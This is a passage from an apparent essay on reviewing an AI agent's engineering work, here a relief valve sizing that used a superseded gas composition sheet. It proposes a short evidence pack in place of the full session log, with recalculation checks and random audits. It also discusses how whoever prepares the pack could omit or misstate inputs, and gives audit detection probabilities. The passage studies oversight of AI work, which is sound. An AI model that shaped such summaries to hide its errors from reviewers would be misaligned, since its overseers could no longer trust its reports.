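| Calculating the inlet pressure loss | AI agent | Nobody yet |
| Writing the memo | AI agent | Second engineer, against items 2 and 3 |

The item also gives the model version and the instructions.

**5. Open issues.** The firm needs a larger valve, which will let more gas through and raise the pressure loss in the inlet pipe. Someone has to recalculate that loss. Someone should also find out whether other calculations used revision B and why the agent could still open it.

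**6. Index to the full log.** Each input and result has a link to its exact place in the log. The entry for the molecular weight gives the file's hash and links to the line at step 37 that contains the value 44. The index ends with a list of all 60 files in the session.

The second item shows that the sheet was superseded by listing the revision the agent used beside the one in the register. This works only if the "current" column comes from the register. If the agent filled it in, it might well describe revision B as current. Software could fill in the column by looking up each document number, so this check would take very little work.

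The recalculation shows how much the old sheet matters and offers some protection if the second item is wrong. The two areas differ by a factor of 862/780, or about 1.105. Its square is about 1.22, the ratio of 44 to 36, so an engineer who knows that the area varies as 1/√M could trace the discrepancy to the molecular weight. But if the second engineer had copied the inputs from the memo, the recalculation would have given 780 mm² and made the wrong area seem more reliable.

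The pack would be about 1,500 words, roughly a thousandth of the length of the log. The approving engineer could read it in just over six minutes and use the rest of the 11 minutes to open step 37. This would take perhaps half a day of the second engineer's time. For less dangerous work, the firm might leave out the recalculation and keep the list of inputs.

### Who selects the evidence

A pack leaves out about 99.9% of the log, so whoever prepares it can hide things. A firm could omit an input, describe a cursory check as a full one, or repeat a calculation until it got the answer it wanted. A reader who received only the pack could not tell. This objection is serious because a short, well-organised pack may also be more persuasive than a disorderly log.

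The usual reply is that the firm keeps the full log and lets a reviewer compare random parts of it with the pack. This works only if the sample includes a step that contradicts the pack and the reviewer recognises the contradiction. A reviewer who picks 20 of the 400 steps has a 5% chance of picking step 37. If 20 of the steps contradict the pack, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 65%.

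Sampling whole packs works better. Suppose a firm issues 50 packs a year and misrepresents something in 10 of them. An auditor who picks 10 packs at random and traces every claim back through the log has about a 92% chance of picking at least one of the bad packs. If only one of the 50 is bad, the chance is 20%. Random audits therefore discourage habitual misrepresentation but offer little protection against an isolated case. The auditor should choose the sample after the firm has fixed both the packs and the log, for instance by sending their hashes to an outside timestamping service. No sample will reveal something the firm kept out of the log.

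The firm can also do less selecting. If a regulator or customer prescribes the six items, a missing one is obvious. Software can generate the list of files from the log, with no selection. Sorted by document number, a list of the 60 files would fit on two pages, with revisions B and C of the composition sheet on adjacent lines.
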